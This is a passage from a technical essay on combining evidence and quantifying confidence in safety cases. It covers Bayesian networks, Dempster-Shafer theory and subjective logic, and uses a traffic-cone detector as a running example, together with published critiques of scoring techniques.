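If both α and p are 10%, the total doubt is 19% and the confidence is 81%. More testing of the same kind reduces α, but the total doubt never falls below p.

A second line of evidence with different assumptions can raise confidence. Let r be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood assume, again cautiously, that two sound lines are no better than one, so the doubt becomes α(1 − r) + r. If the two sets of assumptions fail independently, r is 1% and confidence rises from 81% to 89.1%. If r is 5%, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, r is 10% and confidence stays at 81%.

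They expect some dependence between the assumptions in practice, because an engineer who learns that one was wrong has reason to think that the team misunderstood the problem more generally, and so to doubt the other. They also cite a study of physical constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements for more than a century, even though many groups around the world were checking each other's work.

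Designing the second line to avoid the known weaknesses of the first may do better than independence. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest this but warn that an argument that relies on weaker assumptions is likely to need more evidence.

### Bayesian networks

When the dependencies are too complicated for a simple formula, an assessor can model them with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to those it influences. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. Software then calculates how an observation about one quantity changes the probabilities of the others.

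Bloomfield and Rushby use one to examine confidence from software tests. Engineers derive both the system and the test oracle, which judges its outputs, from the same specification, so an error there can cause a faulty system and also stop the tests from revealing the fault. The network has these inputs:

- The specification is correct with probability 99%.
- The system is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it isn't.
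- The specification is highly testable with probability 95% if it is correct, and 20% if it isn't. Testable means that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it matches what people actually need.
- The oracle is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct and highly testable, 70% if it is correct but less testable, and at most 2% if it is incorrect.
- A correct system always passes with a correct oracle and passes half the time with a bad one. An incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and more often with a bad one.

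In this model, an incorrect system has a 33.07% chance of passing. If the engineers run the tests only after establishing that the specification is highly testable, that chance falls to 13.33%, and confidence that a system that passes is correct rises from 99.49% to 99.85%. A failed test also becomes more informative, because the chance that a system that fails is correct falls from 59% to 36%. The chance is as high as 59% without the testability check because the oracle may well be wrong.

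(The published probability table doesn't reproduce the first two figures. It puts the chance that an incorrect system passes with a bad oracle at 30%, but the results require about 86%. With 30%, the testability check would reduce the chance of accepting an incorrect system from 13.7% to 7.6%, which is still a large improvement.)

The formulas for combining subclaims could not have shown this benefit because they can't represent a specification that affects two things at once. Bloomfield and Rushby also draw the example as an ordinary argument with three subclaims: the tests passed, the specification is correct and the oracle is correct. They give these 97%, 99% and 92% and report the average, 96%. But the argument appears to need all three subclaims, and they don't cover separate parts of the main claim, so the product, 88%, would be a more natural choice.

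Someone who understands the system has to draw the network, because the argument doesn't record the dependencies that software would need to generate it. The network's tables also need many probabilities that nobody has measured. Bloomfield and Rushby say that theirs were "plucked from the air", and they value the network mainly for "what if" questions. *Assurance 2.0* had already recommended trying a range of values in this way, but it advised against putting numbers on the probabilities in most cases.

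### Good news that lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses algebra to trace how the result of a similar network depends on each input. The claim is that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 1,000. One line of support is a long series of tests in which an oracle found no failures. The other is a mathematical verification that the system meets its specification. A wrong specification can make the verification misleading and probably also makes a wrong oracle more likely, so the two lines are probably not independent.

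A second line of evidence often reduces doubt. In one example, testing or verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. That is a substantial reduction, but multiplying the two doubts would give only 0.0144, about a third of the doubt that remains.

The size of the gain depends heavily on whether errors in the specification and the oracle occur together. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and verification against a correct specification never passes an imperfect system. With the same evidence, the final doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in that case.

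Littlewood and Wright also find cases in which favourable evidence makes the claim less credible. Each row uses a different set of starting beliefs.

| Favourable evidence | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 17,921 tests without a failure | 99.58% | 66.80% |
| A successful verification | 99.97% | 77.06% |
| A successful verification, after 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 96.71% |

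The 17,921 tests found no failures, yet they reduce the assessor's confidence in the system. With these starting beliefs, the assessor thinks that the system is good but almost certainly not perfect, and expects about four failures in 10,000 demands, or about seven in this test. Finding none means that either the system is much better than expected or the oracle is missing failures. The model assumes that a wrong oracle passes everything, so the probability of a wrong oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. Confidence in the system falls because the assessor believes that a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, and that a wrong specification usually produces a bad system.

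Passing verification can likewise reduce confidence that the specification is correct. The assessor thought that the system had less than one chance in 1,000 of passing against a correct specification, whereas under the model's assumptions any system passes against a wrong one.

In the last row, verification alone would raise confidence from 80.01% to 96.59%, and testing alone raises it to 99.96%. But adding verification to the tests multiplies the remaining doubt by almost 90. Littlewood and Wright looked for the reverse case, in which failure-free tests undo part of the gain from a helpful verification, but found none. They also prove that in their model such tests can never lower confidence in the stronger claim that the system is perfect, because a perfect system passes with any oracle.

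These examples show what can happen, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on how often it does. They found the examples by numerical search, and some of the starting beliefs are implausible, such as near certainty that the specification is correct. They also make the deliberately harsh assumption that wrong oracles and specifications let everything through. Still, the reasoning is familiar from machine learning. If a detector suddenly finds every cone in rainy night images, an engineer will probably check whether test images have leaked into the training data before trusting the result.

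### One dataset behind three lines of evidence

Evidence about a learned component can easily look diverse and still share a source of error. Developers may measure accuracy on test images, run robustness tests and try the component in simulation. The robustness tests may just add blur or rain to the same images and reuse their labels, and the simulated scenes may come from the same recordings. If one labelling team misunderstood its instructions, all three results can be wrong in the same direction.

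*SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a language model that writes a skill for an agent, works out what the skill should do, generates test examples and judges the results. Because one model does all of this, several favourable assessments may repeat the same misinterpretation of the goal. *SCAFFOLD* illustrates the effect of such dependence with a standard formula, under which n results with a correlation of ρ between each pair count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. At a correlation of 0.5, three results count as 1.5, and even a very large number count as fewer than two. *SCAFFOLD* warns against applying the formula directly when the correlation is unknown, as it usually is in a safety case.

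*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, argues that developers must check a simulator's physics, sensors and delays against real outcomes, because realistic images don't show that simulated results will hold in the real world. It also recommends grouping generated test scenarios by the cause of failure, so that many variants of one scene aren't mistaken for broad coverage. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) likewise notes that diverse evidence doesn't necessarily provide independent support.

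The effect on the overall figure can be large. Suppose the developers of the cone detector want to use it on real roads, and they have people label the camera images. The labelling instructions don't mention cones that have fallen over, so the labellers skip them. The detector learns to ignore fallen cones, and the test doesn't count them as misses. The robustness tests use the same labels. The simulation team places cones according to the labelled recordings, so every simulated cone is upright.

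Suppose each of the three lines of evidence alone justifies 90% confidence that true recall is at least 95%. The product of doubts gives a combined confidence of 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. But suppose 8 percentage points of each 10% doubt come from the same possible flaw in the labels, one serious enough to make the claim false while leaving all three results looking good. If the labels are sound, each line has a doubt of only about 2.2% (since 0.92 × 0.978 = 0.90), and all three are wrong together about once in 100,000 times. The combined confidence is therefore 0.92 × 0.99999, or 92.0%, only two percentage points higher than from one line alone. The remaining doubt is 8%, which is 80 times the 0.1% that the product of doubts gives.

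The table shows the same calculation for other chances of a flaw, with each line still at 90% on its own.

| Chance of a serious labelling flaw | Confidence from all three lines |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.9% |
| 2% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 95.0% |
| 8% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 90.0% |

Even a 1% chance of a flaw in the shared labels makes the total doubt about ten times the product of the separate doubts. In the 8% row, ten lines of evidence that use the same labels would reduce doubt no further than three, because almost all the remaining doubt comes from the labels.

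Bloomfield and Rushby's method can handle this if the assessor states "the labels are sound" as a sideclaim and judges each line assuming it is true. Multiplying by 0.92 then gives the right answer. If the doubt about the labels is instead included in each of the three confidences, the formula treats it as three unrelated doubts, and multiplying them largely removes it from the result. Herd and colleagues, whose method tracks disbelief and uncertainty as well as belief, also leave dependence between pieces of evidence for future work, and suggest that explicitly representing shared information sources might address it.

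Identifying the shared source also shows what to check next. Suppose a separate team relabels a sample of the images under new instructions, and would find a serious flaw 90% of the time if there were one. If the team finds none, the chance of a flaw drops from 8% to about 0.9%, and confidence in the recall claim rises from 92.0% to 99.1%.

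## How do methods that separate disbelief from ignorance combine evidence?

The probability rules take one number for each subclaim. For the cone detector's subclaim about night and rain, one assessor might choose 0.5 because nobody has tested the detector in those conditions. Another might choose 0.5 because two large test campaigns gave opposite results, one good and one bad. The first assessor needs more tests and the second needs to find out why the results differed, but both enter the same 0.5 into the calculation for the parent claim.

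Probability theory can express the difference if the assessor reports more than one number. A flat distribution over all possible recalls and a narrow one around 50% have the same mean but very different widths. Some researchers prefer to split the judgement itself into belief that the claim is true, belief that it is false, and a remainder that represents ignorance.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

Arthur Dempster laid the foundations of this approach in 1967, and Glenn Shafer extended it in 1976. The assessor divides one unit of "mass" among sets of possible outcomes. For a claim that is either true or false, some mass can go to "true", some to "false", and the rest to the set containing both, which means the assessor can't tell which is right.

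Suppose an assessor assigns a mass of 0.5 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation, and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.5. Plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict the claim, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the gap between the two is the assessor's ignorance. Belief is 0 and plausibility is 1 when there is no evidence, while both are close to 0.5 when evidence is plentiful but evenly split.

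Dempster's rule combines two independent sources:

1. Multiply each mass from one source by each mass from the other.
2. Assign each product to the outcomes that the two sets have in common. "True" and "can't tell" together count as "true".
3. Add up the products of pairs with nothing in common, such as "true" and "false". This sum, K, measures the conflict.
4. Discard K and divide everything else by 1 − K, so that the masses add to one again.

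One source gives masses of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for "true", "false" and "can't tell", and another gives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Multiplying the masses pairwise and adding the products for each outcome gives 0.66 for "true", 0.09 for "false" and 0.06 for "can't tell". The remaining 0.19 is conflict, where one source supports "true" and the other "false". Dividing the three totals by their sum, 0.81, gives (0.815, 0.111, 0.074), so belief in "true" is higher than from either source alone.

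Lotfi Zadeh objected to the fourth step. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, works through his counterexample. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow. Multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 is conflict. After the division, the tumour has a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

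Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, call this normalisation "open to question", particularly for ordinary probability distributions. The doctors' opinions are such distributions. They assign no mass to "can't tell", and each doctor completely rules out the other's favoured diagnosis. If each doctor instead moves 0.01 from the favoured diagnosis to "can't tell", the same rule gives 0.49 each to meningitis and concussion and only 0.015 to the tumour.

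Other rules keep the conflict visible. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of them on a milder version of the example, in which each source gives 0.9 to its favourite and 0.1 to the shared option. Dempster's rule still makes the shared option certain. Yager's rule moves all the conflict, 0.99, to "can't tell", and the rule of Dubois and Prade gives 0.81 to "one of the two favourites".

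### Scoring sufficiency and insufficiency

Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, apply the theory to safety cases. A reviewer gives each piece of evidence one score for sufficiency and another for insufficiency, and the remainder is uncertainty. The insufficiency score is meant to counter confirmation bias. They illustrate this bias with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The people who wrote and reviewed the safety case assumed from past success that the aircraft was safe, and missed the design flaws that destroyed it.

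The method then combines these scores to score the claims higher in the argument. It uses Dempster's rule when two items each support the whole claim, a weighted average when they cover separate parts, and a mixture of the two methods when they partly overlap. If the reviewer finds that part of a claim has no support, the method treats the gap as an extra item that is entirely uncertain.

The worked example is a claim that engineers have dealt with all hazards. The case lists three hazards but provides evidence for only two.

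| Step | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1: formal verification | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Hazard 2: fault tree analysis and testing, by Dempster's rule | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Hazard 2, once the reviewer finds that its justification covers 80% of cases | 0.652 | 0.089 | 0.259 |
| Average of hazards 1 and 2 | 0.726 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Including hazard 3, which has no evidence | 0.484 | 0.063 | 0.453 |
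| Including combined hazards (30% of the claim) and three hazards missing from the list | 0.169 | 0.022 | 0.809 |

Ayoub and colleagues expect a reviewer would probably reject this argument, and the table shows where to start repairing it. A single sufficiency score of 0.169 would not show this, because bad test results could equally have produced the same score.

The insufficiency score is harder to interpret. It falls from 0.094 to 0.022 as the reviewer finds more gaps, because each gap dilutes both scores. This makes sense if the score measures whether the system is unsafe, since an unexamined hazard might be harmless. But if it measures whether the argument is insufficient, as its name suggests, it should not fall, because a reviewer who knows that half the hazards are missing already knows that the argument is insufficient.

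The method also has no rule for premises that must all be true. Ayoub and colleagues deliberately omit one because they think that each premise in a safety case should contribute something without being able to defeat the whole argument, and that a reviewer can check any decisive premise directly. This is an optimistic assumption for a claim that covers every hazard.

They write that they avoid Zadeh's problem because their categories are not independent, but they don't explain how that helps. With only two outcomes, two opposed sources have no third option to agree on, but the rule still discards their conflict. For example, combining evidence scored 0.99 sufficient, 0 insufficient and 0.01 uncertain with contrary evidence scored 0, 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.91 sufficient, 0.08 insufficient and only 0.01 uncertain.

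Not every method based on this theory represents counter-evidence. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) assume that the lowest items in a safety case cannot be false, and set disbelief to zero. Confidence and uncertainty then add to one, so a single number again determines both. When the inferences are certain, their rule for two alternative supports multiplies the doubts, so confidences of 0.5 and 0.75 leave a doubt of 0.125 and a combined confidence of 0.875.

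### Opinions in subjective logic

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, links the three-way split to counting. If r observations favour a proposition and s count against it, the opinion is

- belief b = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief d = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty u = W / (r + s + W)

W is the weight of the prior, usually 2 for a true-or-false proposition. An opinion also has a base rate a, the probability that the assessor would use with no evidence, often 0.5. The expected value is b + a × u, so a is the fraction of the uncertainty u that counts in favour of the proposition.

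| Observations for, against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 500, 500 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 2,334, 106 | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 | 0.9562 |

The first three rows have the same expected value for different reasons, and a single probability would not show the difference. The last row is the cone detector. With these settings, each opinion corresponds to the Beta distribution that a uniform prior would give, so the logic adds no information to the counts, but it provides rules for combining opinions without working on the distributions directly.

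Uncertainty here depends only on the number of observations, so the formula gives 0.0008 for 2,440 cones whether they come from all over the country or from one car park. Herd and Heinemann therefore had to add uncertainty manually.

*Conjunction* gives an opinion that two independent propositions are both true. With base rates of 0.5, Jøsang's formula is

- b = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3
- d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

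and uncertainty takes the rest. The expected values multiply, as probabilities would. One consequence looks odd. If the opinion about one proposition is (0.9, 0, 0.1) and nothing at all is known about the other, belief that both are true is 0.3. This belief comes from the base rate, since no evidence supports the second proposition. *Disjunction* works similarly for "at least one is true".

*Fusion* combines several opinions about the same proposition. Cumulative fusion adds the counts from independent evidence. For the pair (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), it gives about (0.70, 0.16, 0.14), which is more cautious than the (0.81, 0.11, 0.07) from Dempster's rule. Averaging fusion is for dependent evidence, and weighted fusion accounts for how certain each opinion is. The choice matters when evidence overlaps, because entering the same 2,440 cones twice halves the uncertainty under cumulative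 fusion but leaves it unchanged under averaging.

*Conditional deduction* derives an opinion about a conclusion from an opinion about its premise. It needs two more opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if the premise is false. These represent the strength of the inference, much as a sideclaim does in Bloomfield and Rushby's method.

### An opinion for a whole argument

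Herd and colleagues use these operations to give a calculation rule to every element of an argument drawn in GSN. Each claim, assumption and piece of evidence has an opinion, and each link has a pair of conditional opinions. Whoever builds the argument chooses conjunction where a claim needs all of its subclaims, disjunction where one is enough, and fusion where several lines of support back the same thing. An assumption can stay attached as a condition, so the result is "the claim holds if the assumption does". Or the calculation can include the opinion about the assumption, and the method then marks the assumption as used so that nobody applies it twice.

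In Herd and colleagues' example, the top claim needs two branches. In the first, two subclaims independently support the claim that the system mitigates a hazard, but one has no evidence yet. In the second, either of two protective measures is enough. For each conclusion, they choose belief, disbelief and uncertainty values of (0.95, 0, 0.05) if its premise is true and (0, 1, 0) if it is false. With these values, each link multiplies belief by 0.95, moves the lost belief to uncertainty and leaves disbelief unchanged.

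| Claim | Opinion (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) |
|---|---|
| First branch, subclaim with evidence of (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.86, 0.00, 0.14) |
| First branch, subclaim without evidence | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) |
| First branch, after fusion | (0.82, 0.00, 0.18) |
| Second branch, measure with evidence of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
| Second branch, measure with evidence of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
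| Second branch, either measure | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
| Top claim | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

Much of the final uncertainty comes from the assumed links. Even with complete belief in all three pieces of evidence, the top claim gets only (0.86, 0, 0.14). Nobody measured the 0.95. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that larger arguments need many such values.

Fusing an opinion with total ignorance leaves the opinion unchanged, so the subclaim without evidence does not lower the belief, which is 0.86. If the first branch needed both subclaims, the same inputs would give a belief of only 0.29 in the pair. The effect of the missing evidence therefore depends on how the author reads the diagram.

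Ignorance and disbelief are easy to confuse even in this notation. When Herd and colleagues vary the opinion about an assumption, they label (0, 1, 0) "full uncertainty", although by their own definitions it is total disbelief. Under the links they chose for support relations, (0, 1, 0) at the bottom of the argument would make the conclusion certainly false, whereas (0, 0, 1) would leave nothing known about it.

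### What is the cone detector's opinion about?

The count formula has no threshold, so the opinion (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008) is about finding the next cone, not about whether recall is at least 95%. This difference affects every later step. Suppose an assessor combines the result with 80% confidence that the test data represent the roads. Multiplying the opinion's expected value by 0.8 gives 0.76, whatever recall is required. Multiplying the probability that the claim is true by 0.8 instead gives 0.74 for a requirement of 95%, but only 0.14 for 96%.

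An opinion about the claim itself could start from the 93% confidence that the Beta distribution gives for a 95% requirement. The counts of hits and misses don't determine how to divide the other 7% between disbelief and uncertainty. Most of it probably belongs under uncertainty, because the 106 misses don't make the claim 4% false and more testing could resolve the remaining doubt either way.

### When field data arrive

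Suppose the deployed detector misses ten cones in a row. Adding these misses to the counts lowers the expected value only from about 0.956 to 0.952, but it lowers confidence that recall is at least 95% from 93% to about 71%. The method seems slow to respond partly because the expected value is the wrong quantity to watch.

The rest comes from the model, because plain counting treats ten consecutive misses the same as ten misses scattered over a year. At the measured miss rate, ten independent misses in a row would occur about once in 40 trillion sets of ten cones, so an engineer would conclude that something had changed or that the cones weren't independent. A Bayesian model that allowed for sudden changes could support the same conclusion.

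Herd and Heinemann choose a different remedy. They use safety performance indicators, a concept from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim, and a breach in operation counts against that claim. Lagging indicators record outcomes such as accidents, while leading ones, such as perception errors, can give a warning earlier. The cone detector's indicator is a leading one, and the update works as follows:

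1. For each camera frame, the monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector missed. A share of one half or more is a breach.
2. After ten frames, it converts the counts into an opinion. Ten clean frames give (0.83, 0, 0.17). Nine clean frames and one breach give (0.75, 0.08, 0.17).
3. Cumulative fusion adds this opinion to the existing opinion about the claim.
4. An operator called a refuting challenger moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the latest ten frames. Uncertainty stays the same.

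*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) introduced the challenger to calculate the effect of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of an argument.

The penalty is large. If "in proportion" means a simple fraction, and the starting point is the test opinion with no added uncertainty, one breach in ten frames lowers belief from 0.956 to 0.876, and ten breaches lower it to 0.16. After the single breach, belief would need about 443 clean ten-frame windows to return to 0.956. It would recover faster if the starting opinion had more uncertainty.

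In the simulated scene where the detector got several cones wrong at once, belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. By the end of the scenario, both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start. In a segment without breaches, belief rose gradually. These runs show that the rule behaves as its designers intended, but not that a belief of 0.8 after an update is the right number, because Herd and Heinemann did not compare the beliefs with how often the claim turned out to be true.

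They say openly that the rule gives up exact Bayesian updating in return for a prompt response. As a result, the final belief no longer depends only on the evidence and the prior. With ten breaches in 100 frames, belief ends at about 0.41 if each window of ten frames contains one breach, about 0.19 if all ten fall in the first window, and 0.16 if they all fall in the last. Simple counting gives 0.954 in all three cases. An engineer may well want clustered breaches to count for more, but the sizes of these differences come from the window length and the operator, not from any model of how detectors fail. The resulting belief works as an alarm level, but readers shouldn't treat it as a probability.

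Fusion also adds together observations of different things, because the test opinion counts cones and the monitor counts frames. The method assumes that windows are independent, although neighbouring frames mostly show the same cones. Herd and Heinemann leave the correlation between windows for future work. Their published procedure also scores a frame with no cones nearby as a success, so a long drive on a motorway without cones would raise confidence in the cone detector.

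Keeping two records would avoid some of these problems. A breach of the indicator could immediately trigger an investigation or restrict the function. A separate probability, calculated from a stated model, would track confidence in the claim.

### Estimates for each situation

A pooled count also doesn't show where the misses happen. *CUBICS* divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate opinion for each. In a synthetic test with eight situations and known failure rates, its estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 simulated cycles, and their distributions were wider for rare situations.

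The more realistic test used a YOLOv12 detector and 10,000 validation images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. These are the results for finding people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
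| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show that the detector found only five of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. *CUBICS* says that recall here "appears adequate" but more data are needed. The counts suggest instead that recall is inadequate. If the 22 observations are independent, the probability that true recall in these conditions is 50% or more is about 0.5%. Several of the people may have appeared in the same few images, which would weaken that conclusion, but an uncertainty of 0.083 does not mean that the detector's adequacy is an open question.

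The method can also combine the situations into one overall opinion, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, the expected value is again 0.653, because the weights come from the same images. Uncertainty is 0.0017, about 21 times the pooled value, because the calculation now includes doubt about rare situations and about how common each situation is. This is still too small for a reader to notice.

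When it is uncertain which situation the car is in, *CUBICS* divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% chance of clear weather and 20% of fog, a miss adds 0.8 to the clear-weather count of misses and 0.2 to the fog count. Full Bayesian updating would also account for how likely a miss is in each situation. If the detector misses 35% of people in clear weather and 75% in fog, the shares would be about 0.65 and 0.35.

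Misclassifying the conditions matters most where data are scarce. If 1% of the clear-daytime observations were wrongly filed under fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall there would rise from 0.25 to 0.51. *CUBICS* reports that uncertainty increases as such errors accumulate, but its formula lowers uncertainty whenever observations are added, in this case from 0.083 to 0.030. The estimate would therefore become both too high and too certain. The choice of base rate matters less, moving the estimate between 0.22 and 0.28.

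Dividing the domain more finely leaves even less data for each situation, because the number of situations multiplies with every new condition. The test set contained only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. The resulting opinion has an expected recall of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.67, so it mostly reflects the prior. *CUBICS* also gives old and new observations equal weight, even if the detector's performance has drifted, and its overall opinion covers only the situations that someone has defined.

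## How can a high overall figure hide missing or contradicted evidence?

A detector with a pooled recall of 65% can still miss most people in fog. Similarly, the overall figure for a safety case can hide a failed subclaim, and many readers will see only that figure.

### One weak subclaim among five

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of four of the five subclaims about the cone detector: adequate requirements, representative test data, sufficient recall, and detection at night and in rain. The fifth is that the field record shows no excess of misses. The table gives the overall figure under three combination rules.

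| Field record | Fifth subclaim | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As favourable as the other evidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| None, so the assessor leaves the subclaim out | none | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| None, counted as one half | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| None, counted as zero | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicts the claim | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In the last row, drivers' cars have been missing too many cones, yet the average is still 0.78. If the top claim needs all five subclaims, confidence in it can't exceed 0.10, and the average is almost eight times that limit. Five subclaims at 0.78 would give the same average, but that case would have moderate doubt about every subclaim and no contrary evidence. Averaging can hide a low score even more in a larger case. With 19 subclaims at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the average is 0.91.

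The product and the minimum both fall sharply when the field record is bad, but they don't show what is wrong. Five subclaims at about 0.61 would also give a product of 0.08, and the minimum would still be 0.10 if the other four subclaims fell to 0.10. Both rules also give a high figure if the assessor leaves out the fifth subclaim.

The three rows with no field record describe the same evidence, but their averages range from 0.76 to 0.95. Leaving the subclaim out and dividing by four instead of five assumes that the field record will be as favourable as the evidence for the other four subclaims. Counting the subclaim as 0.5 assumes even odds that it is true, and counting it as 0 assumes it is false although nobody has examined it. An assessor who doesn't want to choose can report the range from 0.76 to 0.96, which comes from setting the fifth subclaim to 0 and then to 1.

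How missing evidence is scored also affects what a team gains by withholding bad results. Suppose the first field data contradict the claim, and reporting them gives an average of 0.78. Removing the subclaim raises the average to 0.95, while calling the record "not yet available" and counting it as one half raises it to 0.86. Of these options, only counting the missing record as zero gives a lower average than reporting the data.

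Zero can be too harsh, though, because no new function has a field record at launch. The team could instead make a narrower top claim that doesn't need one, such as "the detector is safe enough for a monitored trial with 200 cars", so that readers can see the gap in the wording of the claim.

### Two different reasons for 0.5

In subjective logic, total ignorance (0, 0, 1) and evenly split evidence (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same expected value, 0.5, at the usual base rate.

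The difference between them also disappears higher up the argument. Suppose the first four subclaims each have the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1), whose expected value is 0.95. The next table shows the average belief, disbelief and uncertainty across all five subclaims, which is how Ayoub and colleagues combine claims that cover separate parts.

| Evidence for the fifth subclaim | Its opinion | Average opinion | Expected value |
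|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 1) | (0.72, 0, 0.28) | 0.86 |
| Evenly split | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.82, 0.10, 0.08) | 0.86 |
| Mostly contrary | (0.05, 0.85, 0.10) | (0.73, 0.17, 0.10) | 0.78 |

A report that gives all three numbers lets the reader distinguish missing evidence from contradicted evidence. It still doesn't show where the problem is, because an average disbelief of 0.17 across five subclaims could come from one at 0.85 and four at zero, or from all five at 0.17. Herd and colleagues intend their method to let users trace confidence back to the evidence and find weak links, but a reader can do this only if the report includes the opinions on the subclaims.

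### Twelve techniques and their counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway looked for this kind of failure in published techniques. They collected twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, and one uses weighted averages.

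Many of the papers support their technique with an example where the calculation gives a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway argue that one such example is little evidence that the technique works in other cases, but that a single implausible answer shows it can't always be trusted. They therefore tried to reproduce each published example and then changed the evidence. Where possible, they kept the original structure, weights and combination rules so that a technique's inventors could not easily blame an odd result on misuse.

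They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. They didn't test the other three because two of the papers had no reproducible worked example and the third had an example too unclear to build on.

In six of the nine techniques, evidence for one claim could hide missing evidence or counter-evidence about that claim or another. The table shows this for five techniques, by Ayoub and colleagues, Yamamoto, Denney and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Duan and colleagues.

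| Technique | Bad news in the altered example | Original or favourable result | Result with the bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub | The proof for one of 21 hazards is invalid | Sufficiency 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Yamamoto | The responsible engineer thinks one of ten hazards is probably not under control | 2 on a scale from −2 to 2 | 1.85 |
| Denney | An airspeed probe that the system depends on fails too often | "High" confidence is most likely | "Medium" is most likely |
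| Zeng | Confidence that the software meets one of four safety requirements is very low | 0.988 of the belief is on "very high" | 0.973 |
| Duan | A software test fails, although a proof found no fault | Belief 0.94 | 0.90 |

Averaging explains the first three rows. Zeng and colleagues use a modified version of Dempster's rule, in which agreeing sources reinforce each other, so three well-supported requirements almost completely outweigh the fourth.

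Duan and colleagues use the example of an airport X-ray scanner. A proof gives 0.95 belief that the software works as intended, and a failed test gives 0.95 disbelief, so the combined belief and disbelief are 0.49 each. Adding a code inspection with a belief of only 0.60 raises belief to 0.51 and lowers disbelief to 0.47. But the test may have failed because somebody set a compiler option incorrectly, which reading the source code wouldn't reveal, so the inspection shouldn't push belief above disbelief.

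The system-level result of 0.90 is easier to defend, because this example treats a working timer interlock as enough on its own to prevent a radiation overdose. Engineers should still find out why the test failed. Graydon and Holloway describe such investigations as accepted safety practice. They allow that the cause may be harmless, for example if the testers misread a requirement, and they don't think masking necessarily rules out a technique. But they worry that someone will use the high figure as a reason to skip the investigation.

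The sixth technique, by Cyra and Górski, has almost the opposite problem, because one of its rules multiplies the beliefs for each hazard. In a case with 20 hazards, the result is "very low confidence" when 19 are certainly under control and the last has almost no evidence. It is also "very low confidence" when four are certainly under control and the assessor has at least high confidence about the rest. If ordinary doubts and a serious gap produce the same low figure, engineers have little reason to react to it.

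### Twenty-one hazards or three

Graydon and Holloway extend an example by Ayoub and colleagues to 21 hazards. A formal proof covers each of the first 20, with scores of 0.8 for sufficiency, 0.1 for insufficiency and 0.1 for uncertainty. Fault tree analysis and testing cover the 21st, with scores of 0.815, 0.111 and 0.074. All hazards have equal weight, so the overall sufficiency is (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801.

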